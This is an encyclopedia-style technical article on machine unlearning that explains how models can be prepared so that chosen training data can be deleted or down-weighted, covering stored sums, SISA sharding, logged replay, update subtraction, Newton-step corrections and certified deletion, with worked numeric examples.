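# Built-in forgetting: AI models designed so that the influence of chosen training data can be weakened or removed

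## What built-in forgetting means

Built-in forgetting is the practice of preparing a machine learning model, before or during its training, so that its developer can later weaken or remove the influence of chosen training data. It belongs to the wider field of machine unlearning, which covers any method for making a trained model behave as though some of its data had never been there. A developer might want this when a patient withdraws from a study, a publisher takes back an article, or a security engineer discovers that an attacker planted false records in the training set. Deleting the original file is quick, but it doesn't change the trained model. Training has already used the file to make small changes to millions or billions of numbers, and an ordinary model contains no record of which file caused which change.

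### How training writes data into weights

Those numbers are the model's weights. A neural network computes its output by combining its input with the weights, layer after layer, and what remains of the training data afterwards is whatever the final values of the weights happen to encode. They start out random. The training program takes a record (a labelled photograph, say, or a passage of text), has the network predict the label or the next word, and computes the loss, a number that grows with the error. It also computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Then it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

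$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(z_t;\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $z_t$ for the record, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Real training uses a small batch of records at each step and takes many steps.

The gradient on the right depends on $\theta_t$, which depends on every record that came before. A record used at step 100 therefore changes the parameters at which the program computes the gradient for step 101 and every later step. If the developer had logged the record's own update, subtracting it now would remove its direct effect but not its effect on later updates.

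Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, list this as one of four reasons why deletion from neural networks is hard. Training is also random, because the program draws its batches in a random order. Many different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well, so the final weights cannot be traced to one particular dataset. The researchers also knew of no efficient way to measure how a single record had changed the weights of a deep network. As an illustration, they describe a developer who trains model A further on one extra record to get model B. The developer cannot recover A from B without a saved copy of A. Training from scratch without the record gives a perfectly good model C, but its weights will still differ from A's.

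### Influence as a comparison between two models

Since nobody can read a record's contribution off the weights, researchers define it by comparison: the influence of a record is the difference between the model that exists and the model that training would have produced had the record counted for less, or for nothing. Statistics has a convenient way to write this down. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, treat the fitted model as a function of a list of weights, one for each record (these are separate from the weights inside the network):

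$$\hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,\ell(z_n;\theta)$$

With every $w_n$ at 1, this is ordinary training on all $N$ records. Deletion means setting one $w_n$ to 0, which gives the model that training would produce without that record. Weakening can be defined exactly as setting $w_n$ to a value between 0 and 1.

A toy model might consist of a single number, fitted to three records, 2, 4 and 12, by minimizing squared distance. The best fit is their average, 6. Deleting the 12 lowers the fit to 3, while halving its weight lowers the fit to (2 + 4 + 6) / 2.5, or 4.8. Halving the record's weight therefore removes 1.2 of its 3 points of influence, or 40%.

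Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that the result of the comparison depends on which behaviour of the model is measured, what exactly is done to the record, and how the alternative model is trained. They tested this on a small classifier of clothing pictures, simple enough for exact computation. Ranking the training records by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight, so a result about slightly changing a record's weight may not hold for deleting it.

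Training also involves randomness, so two runs on identical data produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore define a record's influence as its effect on the whole distribution of models that training could produce. They found that some records change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average.

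For a privacy request, developers would probably set a record's weight to 0, which removes its influence entirely. But they also use unlearning to make a model fairer or harder to fool, and in those cases removing a record entirely can throw away useful information. Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, removed records one at a time from a linear model's training data. They found almost no correlation between the change in general performance and the change in either fairness (−0.11) or robustness (−0.16), so removing a record that worsens bias may well make the model worse overall. Fitting a weight to each record improved fairness and robustness more than deletion did, with less loss of general performance. Their method can also raise a helpful record's weight above 1, which increases its influence and so is not forgetting.

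### The withdrawn article

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gives the example of a newspaper that withdraws an investigative article about a company's environmental violations after a language model has been trained on it. The article is the forget set, the training data whose influence the developer has to remove or weaken. The rest of the training data is the retain set. A source is a unit of training data that the developer decides before training to make separately removable. It could be a single article, as in this example, a whole publisher, or a cluster of documents on one topic. The standard for judging the removal or weakening is the retrained model, which a developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. This is usually too expensive for a large language model, so the retrained model is often hypothetical.

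After the deletion, the model should no longer reproduce the article's distinctive passages or supply details that only this article reported, such as the names of whistleblowers inside the company. It should keep what it learned about environmental regulation from other texts, including specific facts that also appear in the article, such as a regulator's fine that several other papers covered. It should also keep what Ghosal and colleagues call inferred facts. The retrained model gets these right even though they appear only in the article, because related material makes them easy to guess. One example might be that a riverside factory discharged its waste into that river.

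This standard applies to a piece of data rather than a fact, so it may not give the newspaper everything it wants. If a blog copied three paragraphs of the article and the blog remains in the retain set, the retrained model may be able to recite those paragraphs, and a faithful deletion would preserve that ability. Removing the paragraphs completely requires finding the copies and adding them to the forget set. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) warns that a forget set assembled for convenience can miss records that contributed to the unwanted content.

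### How close to retraining

Exact deletion produces the same model as retraining without the deleted data. When training is random, retraining can produce different models, so deletion must produce the same distribution of models as retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues use this definition.

Certified deletion asks for slightly less and comes with a proof. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, start from a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $D$, a record $x$ and a removal procedure $M$. They require that for every set $T$ of possible models,

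$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(M(A(D),D,x)\in T)}{P(A(D\setminus x)\in T)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability that training followed by removal ends in $T$, and the bottom is the same probability for training without $x$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the two probabilities are equal, so the deletion is exact. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ neither can exceed the other by more than about 11 per cent, so someone who inspects the finished model learns little about whether it was ever trained on $x$. A looser version allows a small extra difference, $\delta$.

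Approximate deletion aims to match the retrained model without a guarantee of this kind. Some papers, including *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), count certified methods as approximate too.

Even if a model's weights are very close to those of a retrained model, they can still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which every record has its own feature, trained so that a feature's weight stays at zero unless its record is in the data. An approximate deletion that shrinks the weight to a tiny value leaves the model extremely close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight is not zero still knows that the record was there.

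Where there is no proof, developers and outsiders have to rely on tests. One such test is a membership inference attack, in which a tester queries the model with a record and guesses from the predictions whether the record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) reports such attacks on commercial classifiers. After a successful deletion, the attack should do no better on the forget set against the resulting model than against the retrained model.

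A relearning test briefly fine-tunes (further trains) the model on a little of the forgotten data to see whether the rest returns faster than it would in a retrained model. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), such fine-tuning brought back keywords that were not in the fine-tuning text.

### When the preparation happens, and what changes

Post-hoc unlearning changes an ordinary model's weights after training to make it forget. A common method, gradient ascent, applies the training step shown earlier to the forget set with its sign reversed, which raises the loss on the article. Built-in forgetting relies on something the developer set up beforehand, such as stored sums to subtract from, a separate module to drop, neurons reserved for a source, or a memory entry to delete.

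According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), when a model has been trained in several stages, a post-hoc method that uses only the gradients of the forget set, without information about the order of the stages, cannot in general produce the retrained model, because the same correction has different results depending on the model's training history. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping what deletion will need during training, but has to plan for it in advance. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026), which describes a built-in method, states that developers cannot simply apply it to an arbitrary model already in use.

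Deletion methods also differ in whether they change the stored parameters. At update time, the developer changes the parameters once, and every later answer comes from the changed model. At inference time, when the model is answering queries, only the computation changes. The language model of Ghosal and colleagues allows either method. Its operator can permanently set the parameters of the neurons tied to the withdrawn article to zero, or can avoid activating those neurons. Leaving them inactive is suppression, which keeps information out of the outputs while it stays in the stored weights or memory. A user might see no difference between the two methods, but someone who stole the weights of a suppressed model would still have the article's contribution. Zeroing is vulnerable to leakage, in which information from the article has ended up in parts of the system that the deletion does not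 change. Ordinary models also permit both kinds of intervention. For example, an operator can filter the outputs of any model.

Deliberate forgetting differs from the information loss that happens in ordinary training. Weight decay, for example, pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each step, regardless of which records they help the model fit. Networks also lose old skills when they train on new tasks, which researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since McCloskey and Cohen first described it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats this effect as mostly harmful and distinguishes it from deliberate unlearning. Nobody specifies a forget set, so the withdrawn article may or may not fade as the model trains on other data. Some post-hoc methods do use the effect, training further on the retain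 set in the hope that the model will forget the rest.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of designing systems to forget is older than today's language models. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, gave machine unlearning its name and described "forgetting systems" that would trace a piece of data into everything computed from it, including trained models, and undo its effects there. They were motivated partly by the European "right to be forgotten" ruling, under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. The EU's later data protection law turned this into a right to erasure. Their technique builds in forgetting by rewriting the learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a few sums, which are saved with the model. When a deletion request arrives, the record's share is subtracted from those sums. For a detector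 of malicious JavaScript, forgetting data this way took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. They also recognized that forgetting would be harder in algorithms that learn step by step, as neural networks do, because removing one record can disrupt every later step.

Much of the later work on neural networks was post-hoc, but in 2026 several groups argued for preparing models for deletion in advance. In *Models Designed to Forget*, Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) coined the phrase "unlearning by design" for approximate methods and built MUNKEY, an image classifier that keeps record-specific information in an external memory. They argue, mainly on practical grounds, that it makes little sense to train as if no deletion request would ever come, since hospitals know that some patients will withdraw consent and consumer platforms know that some users will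 opt out. They acknowledge that Bourtoule and colleagues had already prepared for deletion by splitting the training data in advance, though that method requires some retraining for each request. A few months later, Ghosal and colleagues made a similar argument for language models with millions of separately removable sources. "Unlearning by design" refers to when the preparation takes place and doesn't imply complete deletion. Laguna and colleagues themselves call the separation in their model an architectural bias, not a formal guarantee.

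## Deletion that gives the same model as retraining

Exact deletion is easiest in systems like Cao and Yang's, where the model depends on its training data only through a few stored sums. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes these sums as a layer between the learning algorithm and the data.

### Subtracting a record from stored sums

Ridge regression is a simple case. In its smallest version the model has one input feature $x$ and one weight $w$, and it predicts $wx$. Training chooses the weight that minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty, $\lambda w^2$, which discourages large weights. The solution has an exact formula:

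$$w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + \lambda}$$

Suppose the penalty $\lambda$ is 1 and the three records $(x, y)$ are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7). The upper sum is 2 + 6 + 21 = 29 and the lower sum is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, so the weight is 29/(14 + 1), or about 1.93. To delete the third record, the developer subtracts 21 from the upper sum and 9 from the lower one, which gives a weight of 8/(5 + 1), or about 1.33. Training from scratch on the first two records would produce the same sums and therefore the same weight.

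The same method can weaken a record's influence. To halve the third record's weight in training, the developer subtracts half of each share and gets 18.5/10.5, or 1.76. This changes the model by 0.17, about 29% of the 0.60 change that full deletion would make.

Practical models have many features and several classes, so the sums become tables of numbers:

$$G=\sum_z \phi_z\phi_z^\top,\qquad B=\sum_z \phi_z y_z^\top,\qquad W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}B$$

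Here $\phi_z$ is the list of $d$ features for record $z$, and $y_z$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. $G$ has $d \times d$ entries no matter how many records went into it. The developer needs the record one last time to compute what to subtract.

Repeated subtraction could let rounding errors build up. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) deleted 1,000 images one after another from ridge classifiers on six sets of features. The final weights were within a billionth of the retrained ones, and the test predictions were identical. With 45,000 training images and about 1,500 features, each deletion was 52 to 70 times faster than retraining. The speedup is limited because solving for $W$ takes about $d^3/3$ operations, even to delete a single image. The researchers also proved that any method that can carry out every possible single deletion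 exactly must store on the order of $d^2$ numbers, so the sums are about as compact as such a method allows.

The approach depends on the squared error. With most other losses a comparable correction, called a Newton step, leaves a small error behind.

### Retraining only a part: SISA

Neural networks trained by gradient descent have no such sums to subtract from. Bourtoule and colleagues accepted that some retraining was unavoidable and tried to make it small. Their method, SISA training (for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), appeared at a security conference in 2021. It prepares for deletion as follows:

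1. The developer splits the training data at random into separate shards, with each record in one shard only.
2. Each shard gets its own model, called a constituent. The constituents never exchange weights or gradients.
3. The developer divides each shard further into slices. The constituent trains on the first slice, and the program saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights). It then trains on the first two slices together, saves again, and continues until it has used the whole shard.
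4. When a query arrives, every constituent predicts a label and the majority wins.

The voting rule is deliberately simple because a combiner that learned how much weight to give each constituent model would itself depend on training data. The developer might then have to retrain the combiner too after a deletion.

To delete a record, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the checkpoint saved just before that slice, and resumes training without the record. The other constituents stay the same. The deletion is exact because none of the remaining weights were trained on the record. With 20 shards, one request requires retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. Slicing saves less. It speeds up retraining for a single request by a factor of at most 1.5 on average, because the later stages repeat all the earlier slices and take up most of the training time.

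Savings shrink when several requests arrive together, since random requests land in different shards. With $S$ shards and $K$ requests, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

With 20 shards, 10 deletion requests affect about 40% of the shards, 30 affect about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.785), and 60 affect 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues put the practical limit at about three requests per shard, beyond which processing a batch takes about as much computation as retraining everything once. A developer who has to act on each request immediately saves more computation, because the alternative is a full retraining every time.

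The researchers argue that this range is wide enough in practice, citing evidence that people request deletion of only about one record in a million. But the limit applies to the number of requests, not their share of the data. At that rate, a dataset of a billion records would bring about 1,000 requests, so the developer would need more than 330 shards or have to process the requests in smaller batches. It also helps to know who is likely to request deletion, because the developer can group their records in a few small shards. The researchers warn that this could make predictions less fair if the people most likely to withdraw belong to groups that the model already treats badly.

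More shards also mean less data for each constituent. On two simple tasks, predicting shopping categories and reading house numbers, using 20 shards with 50 slices each lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Deletion was 4.6 times faster than retraining for 8 requests on the shopping data and 2.5 times faster for 18 requests on the house numbers. ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was much harder. Twenty shards leave each constituent with roughly 64 photographs per class, and splitting the data lowered first-guess accuracy by about 19 percentage points on average (a single model scored 76%). Deletion was only 1.36 times faster than retraining for 39 requests.

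Much of this loss can be avoided if the constituent models have less to learn. Bourtoule and colleagues started each one from a network already trained on ImageNet, then trained it on one of 10 shards of a different set of photographs. This reduced the gap to about 4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained only ridge classifiers on top of fixed features from a public network, and the loss with 20 shards was at most about 0.12 points. In both cases, though, deletion doesn't remove the influence of the data used to train the starting network.

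### Networks with written weights

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted exact deletion to cover every weight, and also the decisions that developers make around the fit. Developers usually try several settings and keep the best one, and they may let a model label extra data for itself. The paper, a preprint from December 2026, handles both for what it calls written networks, whose weights come from fixed designs and exact formulas instead of gradient descent. (For ordinary trained networks, it offers a proof that output tests cannot show that data are gone, and a study of backdoors.)

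The pipeline has four stages. *Write* turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, using 544 hand-designed edge and colour filters and a random projection fixed in advance. *Fit* computes ridge weights from the sums. *Select* tries eight values of the penalty and keeps the one that scores best on a validation set of labelled images held back from the fit. *Augment* uses the current model's top guesses to label 44,000 unlabelled images, adds them to the sums at reduced weight, and fits again. This stage runs three times.

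A deletion request may name images from the labelled, unlabelled or validation set. *Write* does not have to change, and *Fit* needs only a subtraction. *Select* and *Augment* are harder because they choose whichever option scores highest. Removing one person's photograph shifts the weights a little, and an image that the model had narrowly labelled "cat" may now be labelled "dog". The next round then fits different labels, which can change the labels of more images. Rerunning the whole pipeline would account for these changes, but it would be slow.

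The margin rule identifies the images that could flip. It starts from an exact formula for how far the weights move when the developer deletes the forget set $F$ from a ridge fit:

$$W'-W = A'^{-1}\sum_{z\in F}\phi_z\left(\phi_z^\top W - y_z^\top\right)$$

$A'$ is $G+\lambda I$ after the subtraction, and the bracketed term is the old model's error on the deleted record. In the one-feature example, the old model predicted 5.8 for the third record instead of 7, an error of −1.2. The weight therefore changes by 3 × (−1.2) / 6 = −0.6. This takes it from 1.93 to 1.33, the same result as before.

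The size of this change, $\|\Delta\|$, is the largest factor by which $W'-W$ can stretch a list of features. The gap between two classes' scores on an image can change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\phi\|\,\|\Delta\|$, where $\|\phi\|$ is the length of the image's feature list. An image's margin is the gap between its top two scores, divided by $\|\phi\|$. If the margin is larger than $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$, the predicted label cannot change.

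For example, an image with a feature length of 2 might score 0.62 for cat and 0.55 for dog, so its margin is 0.035. If the weights move by 0.01, the threshold is 0.014 and the image will certainly still be classified as a cat. If they move by 0.03, the threshold is 0.042 and the program has to check the image again.

In each round of deletion, the program computes the new weights, relabels the borderline images, corrects the sums for any whose labels changed, and moves on to the next fit. *Select* uses the same rule to decide which validation images need rescoring. Each round starts with the weights a full rerun would have at that point and ends with the labels the rerun would assign, so the final model is also the same. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, a fixed rule for ties, and features that no deletable image has influenced.

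That last condition is strict enough that even a single number can violate it. In their first runs, the researchers set the overall scale of the features using 2,000 training images, which someone might ask to delete. They repeated the main runs with a scale computed from random noise.

To test whether the result holds despite rounding error, they sent 2,400 deletion requests to pipelines on three image datasets and compared each outcome with a full rerun. Every request gave the same penalty and labels as the rerun, and the weights agreed up to rounding error. This agreement was not trivial, because the penalty and labels did change. With the hand-designed filters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, hundreds of labels flipped in each round, and deleting a labelled image changed the selected penalty 20% of the time.

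A simpler exact version without the margin rule, which stores the same sums but rechecks every image, achieved most of the speed-up. Margins helped most when the deleted image came from the unlabelled pool, cutting the time from 177 to 20 milliseconds in one setting. On datasets with 100 or 200 classes, many images are borderline, and deleting a labelled image was only about three times faster than a rerun. The rechecks require the developer to store features for the whole pool, up to 1.14 GB in these tests, and to erase the requester's entries from that store too.

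Accuracy is the main weakness. The fully written network got 49% of CIFAR-10 test images right, and self-training lowered this to 45.5%. This is partly because the pipeline had only 1,000 labels; the same filters reach 66% with 45,000. Accuracy rose to 98% when the researchers replaced the filters with DINOv2, a public image network that they left unchanged (a frozen backbone). But the guarantee then excludes DINOv2's own training data, so a person whose photograph helped to train it cannot have the photograph removed this way. None of the experiments produced a model with both high accuracy and a guarantee covering all of its training data.

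### Why the old model can give the deletion away

Exact deletion does not protect the deleted records from an attacker who has both the old and new models, because the difference between the models depends on those records. The right side of the formula for $W'-W$ contains only the deleted records, the old model's errors on them and the matrix $A'$.

The one-feature example shows how an attacker might use this. After the deletion, the squared error on the deleted record (3, 7) rises from 1.44 to 9, while the error on (1, 2) rises only from 0.004 to 0.44 and the error on (2, 3) falls. An attacker who has all three records and both models can guess from these changes which record was deleted.

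Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how well attacks could identify deleted images, using 256 small ridge classifiers. They trained each classifier on 2,500 images, then exactly deleted a random 250. They scored the attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen deleted image above a randomly chosen other image, so 0.5 is guessing. A membership inference attack on the model after deletion scored 0.501, the same as on a retrained model. An attack that compared the errors of the models before and after deletion scored 0.953. On other datasets and backbones, the scores for batches of 250 ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

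Deleting images in larger batches made the attack only slightly less successful. Its AUC fell from 0.9998 for a single image to 0.987 for a batch of 50. Showing users only the predicted label, without scores, brought this attack close to guessing on CIFAR-10 and to 0.54 on CIFAR-100, though the researchers did not try stronger attacks on labels. They had also deliberately overfit the classifiers so that they would leak information, and the figures may be lower for models that memorize less.

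Full retraining would not help, because it would produce the same pair of models. Hiding who asked for deletion requires an extra defence, such as adding random noise to every published model and proving that the noise is large enough. The paper does not test any such defence. One could matter a great deal to a hospital whose patients withdraw from a study, since the withdrawal itself may be sensitive.

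### Replaying a logged training run

Sharding a language model would mean running many language models side by side, and hand-written features are far from sufficient to build a language model. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps ordinary gradient training and logs the run so precisely that a computer can repeat it without the deleted text.

For every small batch, the log contains the identifiers of its records in order, the random seed, the learning rate (the step size) and the training step the batch belongs to. The developer also has to keep the retained data, the same software and type of GPU, and a series of checkpoints. Each checkpoint includes the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that tracks running averages of past gradients. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log took only 4.1 MB, while one checkpoint took 11.1 GB.

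When a deletion request arrives, the program finds the first step that used any of the deleted records and loads the latest checkpoint from before that step. It then repeats the rest of the run, replacing each deleted record with a dummy text that has a weight of zero, so the slot stays in the batch but adds nothing to the loss. The loss has to be a sum over the batch, because with an average, removing one record could change the divisor and therefore the size of every other record's contribution.

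The replay produces the same model and optimizer state, bit for bit, as the same run with the deleted texts' slots left empty from the start. Whether this counts as exact deletion depends on the definition of retraining. An ordinary retraining run would pack the remaining texts into new batches, which changes the order of the updates and often their number. Abdullah X tried ordinary retraining on a model with 160 million parameters for four deletion requests, and the weights differed from the replay's each time. Both methods use only the retained data, but the replay is guaranteed to match only a retraining run that preserves the slots.

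Abdullah X tested the replay on three language models. In the largest test, which deleted a random 5% of the training texts, the replay exactly matched the reference run in all 2,775,208,960 of the model's numbers. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have gone unnoticed. All the runs used a single GPU and started from models that someone else had already trained, so deletion did not extend to the original training data. Each experiment handled only one deletion request. A second request would be more complicated, because checkpoints saved after training first used a deleted record still contain that record's influence and would need replacing.

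The cost depends on where the deleted records sit in the run. If there are $m$ of them at random positions in a single pass through the data, the first one comes on average $1/(m+1)$ of the way through. The program must repeat everything after it, an expected share of about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

Deleting one record means repeating half the run on average, and deleting 20 means repeating 95%. In the test on the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183. Deleting data that came late in training requires less repetition. One such request on the smaller model required repeating only 41% of the steps. If training goes over the data several times, this saving mostly disappears, because every record is used in the first pass.

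### Requests that depend on the published model

The calculations so far have treated deletion requests as random, or at least unrelated to the model. But people may ask for deletion because of what a published model does, and such requests are called adaptive. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives the example of security researchers who demonstrate a privacy attack on a minority group, after which members of that group ask for their data to be deleted.

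There are good reasons to allow deletion requests that respond to earlier deletions. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a company that collects all its requests, processes them together and publishes a final model, which then repeats personal information about a man called Bob. Bob can do nothing about it, but Alice has a remedy because she can still make a request after seeing the effects of other people's deletions.

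But adaptive requests can invalidate the guarantee of methods that reuse random choices from training. Suppose a developer assigns 100 records to two SISA shards by tossing a coin for each, and people can work out from the published predictions who is in shard A. If everyone in shard A then asks for deletion, SISA leaves that shard empty and keeps all the remaining records in shard B. Retraining would involve a new coin toss for each remaining record. If 50 records remain, the chance that all of them would land in shard B is about one in a quadrillion.

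The constituent models no longer contain anything learned directly from the deleted records. But the arrangement of the remaining data now depends on the old model, which did learn from them, so an observer could tell that the system was not freshly retrained. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is a real failure, not just a gap in the proofs. The researchers attacked two versions of SISA on three image datasets and obtained models that differed clearly from retrained ones, although both versions delete perfectly when people choose their requests in advance.

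Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same problem in models that build their features from randomly chosen training records, called centres. In a simulation with 60 records and 6 centres, a requester who could see the centres deleted 6 other records. All 6 centres stayed, while retraining would have picked an average of 0.67 of them again.

Methods without random choices are safe because they have no randomness for a requester to discover and exploit. These include ridge regression with stored sums and the written pipeline, once its features are fixed. Methods that draw new random numbers after each request are also safe, although for SISA this would mean reassigning all the records and retraining every constituent. Logged replay reuses the original order and seeds. It would still match its own reference run whichever records people asked to delete, but someone who could infer the order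 might be able to choose requests that make the result differ from a newly shuffled run.

Gupta and colleagues also found a way to repair SISA. The developer adds noise when combining the constituents' votes, so that the published predictions reveal very little about the random choices made in training. This is differential privacy, which is normally used to hide individual records, applied to the algorithm's random choices instead. They proved that, with this noise, a deletion guarantee for requests chosen in advance also holds for adaptive requests in a slightly weaker form. SISA's exact deletion therefore becomes a kind of certified deletion. In their experiments, less noise than the proof requires was enough to stop their own attacks.

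## Approximate weight corrections made for each request

Exact deletion limits the developer to simple models or requires repeating part of the training. It takes less computation to keep an ordinary network and, for each deletion request, calculate a change to its weights that should bring it close to a model retrained without the data. Several of these methods still count as built-in forgetting because the correction depends on something the developer saved or added in advance, such as a log of updates, random noise in the loss or a large collection of checkpoints.

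### Subtracting logged updates

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed the most direct correction. During training, the developer notes which records went into each batch and saves the change $\Delta_b$ that each batch $b$ made to the weights. The final weights are the starting weights plus all these changes. To delete the forget set, the developer subtracts the changes made by every batch in $S$, the batches that contained any of its records:

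$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{b\in S}\Delta_b$$

Subtracting a record's logged update does not generally produce the model that retraining without the record would. Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the next record. On the records 2, 12 and 4, it moves to 1, then 6.5, then 5.25, so the log contains +1, +5.5 and −1.25. Subtracting the update for the 12 leaves −0.25, whereas training on 2 and 4 alone gives 2.5. The last update was negative only because the 12 had moved the number above 4, and the subtraction does not correct that update.

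Subtraction also removes whatever the model learned from the other records in the same batches. Graves and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, a standard image network, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy stayed close to the original when they removed no more than 1% of the batches. Beyond that it dropped quickly, though a little further training restored it. A few deletions can reach this limit, because every record appears in one batch in each pass through the data. With 50,000 images in batches of 64, about eight deletions at random positions affect 1% of the batches. Larger batches make the damage worse, according to *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024).

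A membership inference attack identified 97% of the targeted CIFAR-100 records as training data before the subtraction and none immediately afterwards. Continued training on the remaining data took three passes to reach the same score. Graves and colleagues did not compare the subtraction with a retrained model, and they warn that such attacks do not measure how much information a model still holds. After they removed a whole class, the digit 3, an attack that reconstructs typical images of a class still produced dark, jumbled pictures that hinted at the digit's shape.

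The log takes up a lot of space because each update is as large as the model itself. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, one batch's update takes up thousands of times more space than Abdullah X's entire replay log. A developer who knows which records people might withdraw can save only the updates from batches that contain those records.

### The Newton step

A more accurate correction estimates where the best weights would be without the record. At the end of training, the gradient of the total loss is zero, so the deleted record's gradient exactly balances the gradient of everything else. Once the record is gone, the remaining loss has a slope at the current weights. Its curvature gives the rate at which that slope changes as the weights move, and dividing the slope by the curvature gives an estimate of the distance to the new minimum:

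$$w_{\text{new}} = w + H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;w)$$

Here $\nabla\ell(z;w)$ is the gradient of the deleted record's loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the loss that remains after the deletion, including any penalty on large weights. Statisticians call the correction $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ the record's influence function. To halve a record's weight instead of deleting it, the developer uses half its gradient and keeps half its second derivatives in $H$.

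For ridge regression the step is exact, because the squared error has the same curvature everywhere. In the earlier one-feature example, dividing the deleted record's gradient of −7.2 by the remaining curvature of 12 gives a change of −0.6, the same as subtracting from the stored sums.

In logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, the curvature varies with the weights. The simplest version has one number, $\theta$, and no features. Training it on 10 answers, 6 of them "yes", gives $\theta = \log(6/4)$, or 0.4055. Deleting one "yes" should lower this to $\log(5/4)$, or 0.2231, but the Newton step gives 0.2203, an error of about 0.0028. With 600 "yes" answers out of 1,000, the same deletion leaves an error of about 0.0000003. With 100 times more data, the error is about 10,000 times smaller, in line with the quadratic rate that Guo and colleagues report for regularized linear models.

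### Adding noise to certify the deletion

Even a tiny error could reveal the deleted record, so Guo and colleagues hide it with noise. Before training, they draw a random vector $b$ and add the term $b^\top w$ to the loss. After a Newton step, the loss on the remaining data still has a small gradient $u$ at the new weights. These weights would exactly minimize that loss if the developer had drawn $b-u$ instead of $b$. When the noise is spread widely enough, the two draws are almost equally likely, so an observer who sees the weights cannot reliably tell an approximate deletion from retraining.

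This turns the noise into a budget. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total size of the leftover gradients must stay below

$$\frac{\sigma\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the noise has to be about 4.4 times as large as the total error it covers. After each deletion, the program adds a bound on the new error to a running total. When the total reaches the limit the noise can cover, the developer retrains with fresh noise. Unusual records, such as oddly shaped digits, add more to the total because they have moved the weights further.

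More noise allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate. Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of scenes, using a linear classifier on top of a fixed image network. Allowing more than 10,000 deletions before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining the classifier. The guarantee did not cover the billion Instagram images used to train the image network.

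*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) analyses a method that takes one Newton step and then adds random noise to the weights, so the original training needs no random term.

### Why deep networks are harder

The Newton step assumes a convex loss, with a single minimum that the developer can locate from the loss's slope and curvature. A deep network's loss has many minima, and retraining may end in a different one. The loss's Hessian is also enormous, with a billion times a billion second derivatives for a network with a billion weights.

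*On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes another obstacle. In a trained network, the loss is almost flat in many directions, so the Hessian has many eigenvalues at or near zero and is not invertible. The usual repairs can still produce huge steps. If the slope in one direction is 0.01 and the curvature is 0.000001, the Newton step has a length of 10,000. Damping adds a small constant to every curvature to prevent division by zero, but a constant that is too small still ruins the model. Bui and colleagues add a cubic penalty on the distance that the weights move, which sets the damping automatically. Their method was competitive with the best existing ones, but it provides no certificate.

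*SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning methods, calls non-convexity a key barrier to certified deletion in deep networks and describes two main responses, one of which extends the Newton step. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proves an error bound that does not require a convex loss, but the bound is looser than for convex models, so the developer must add more noise.

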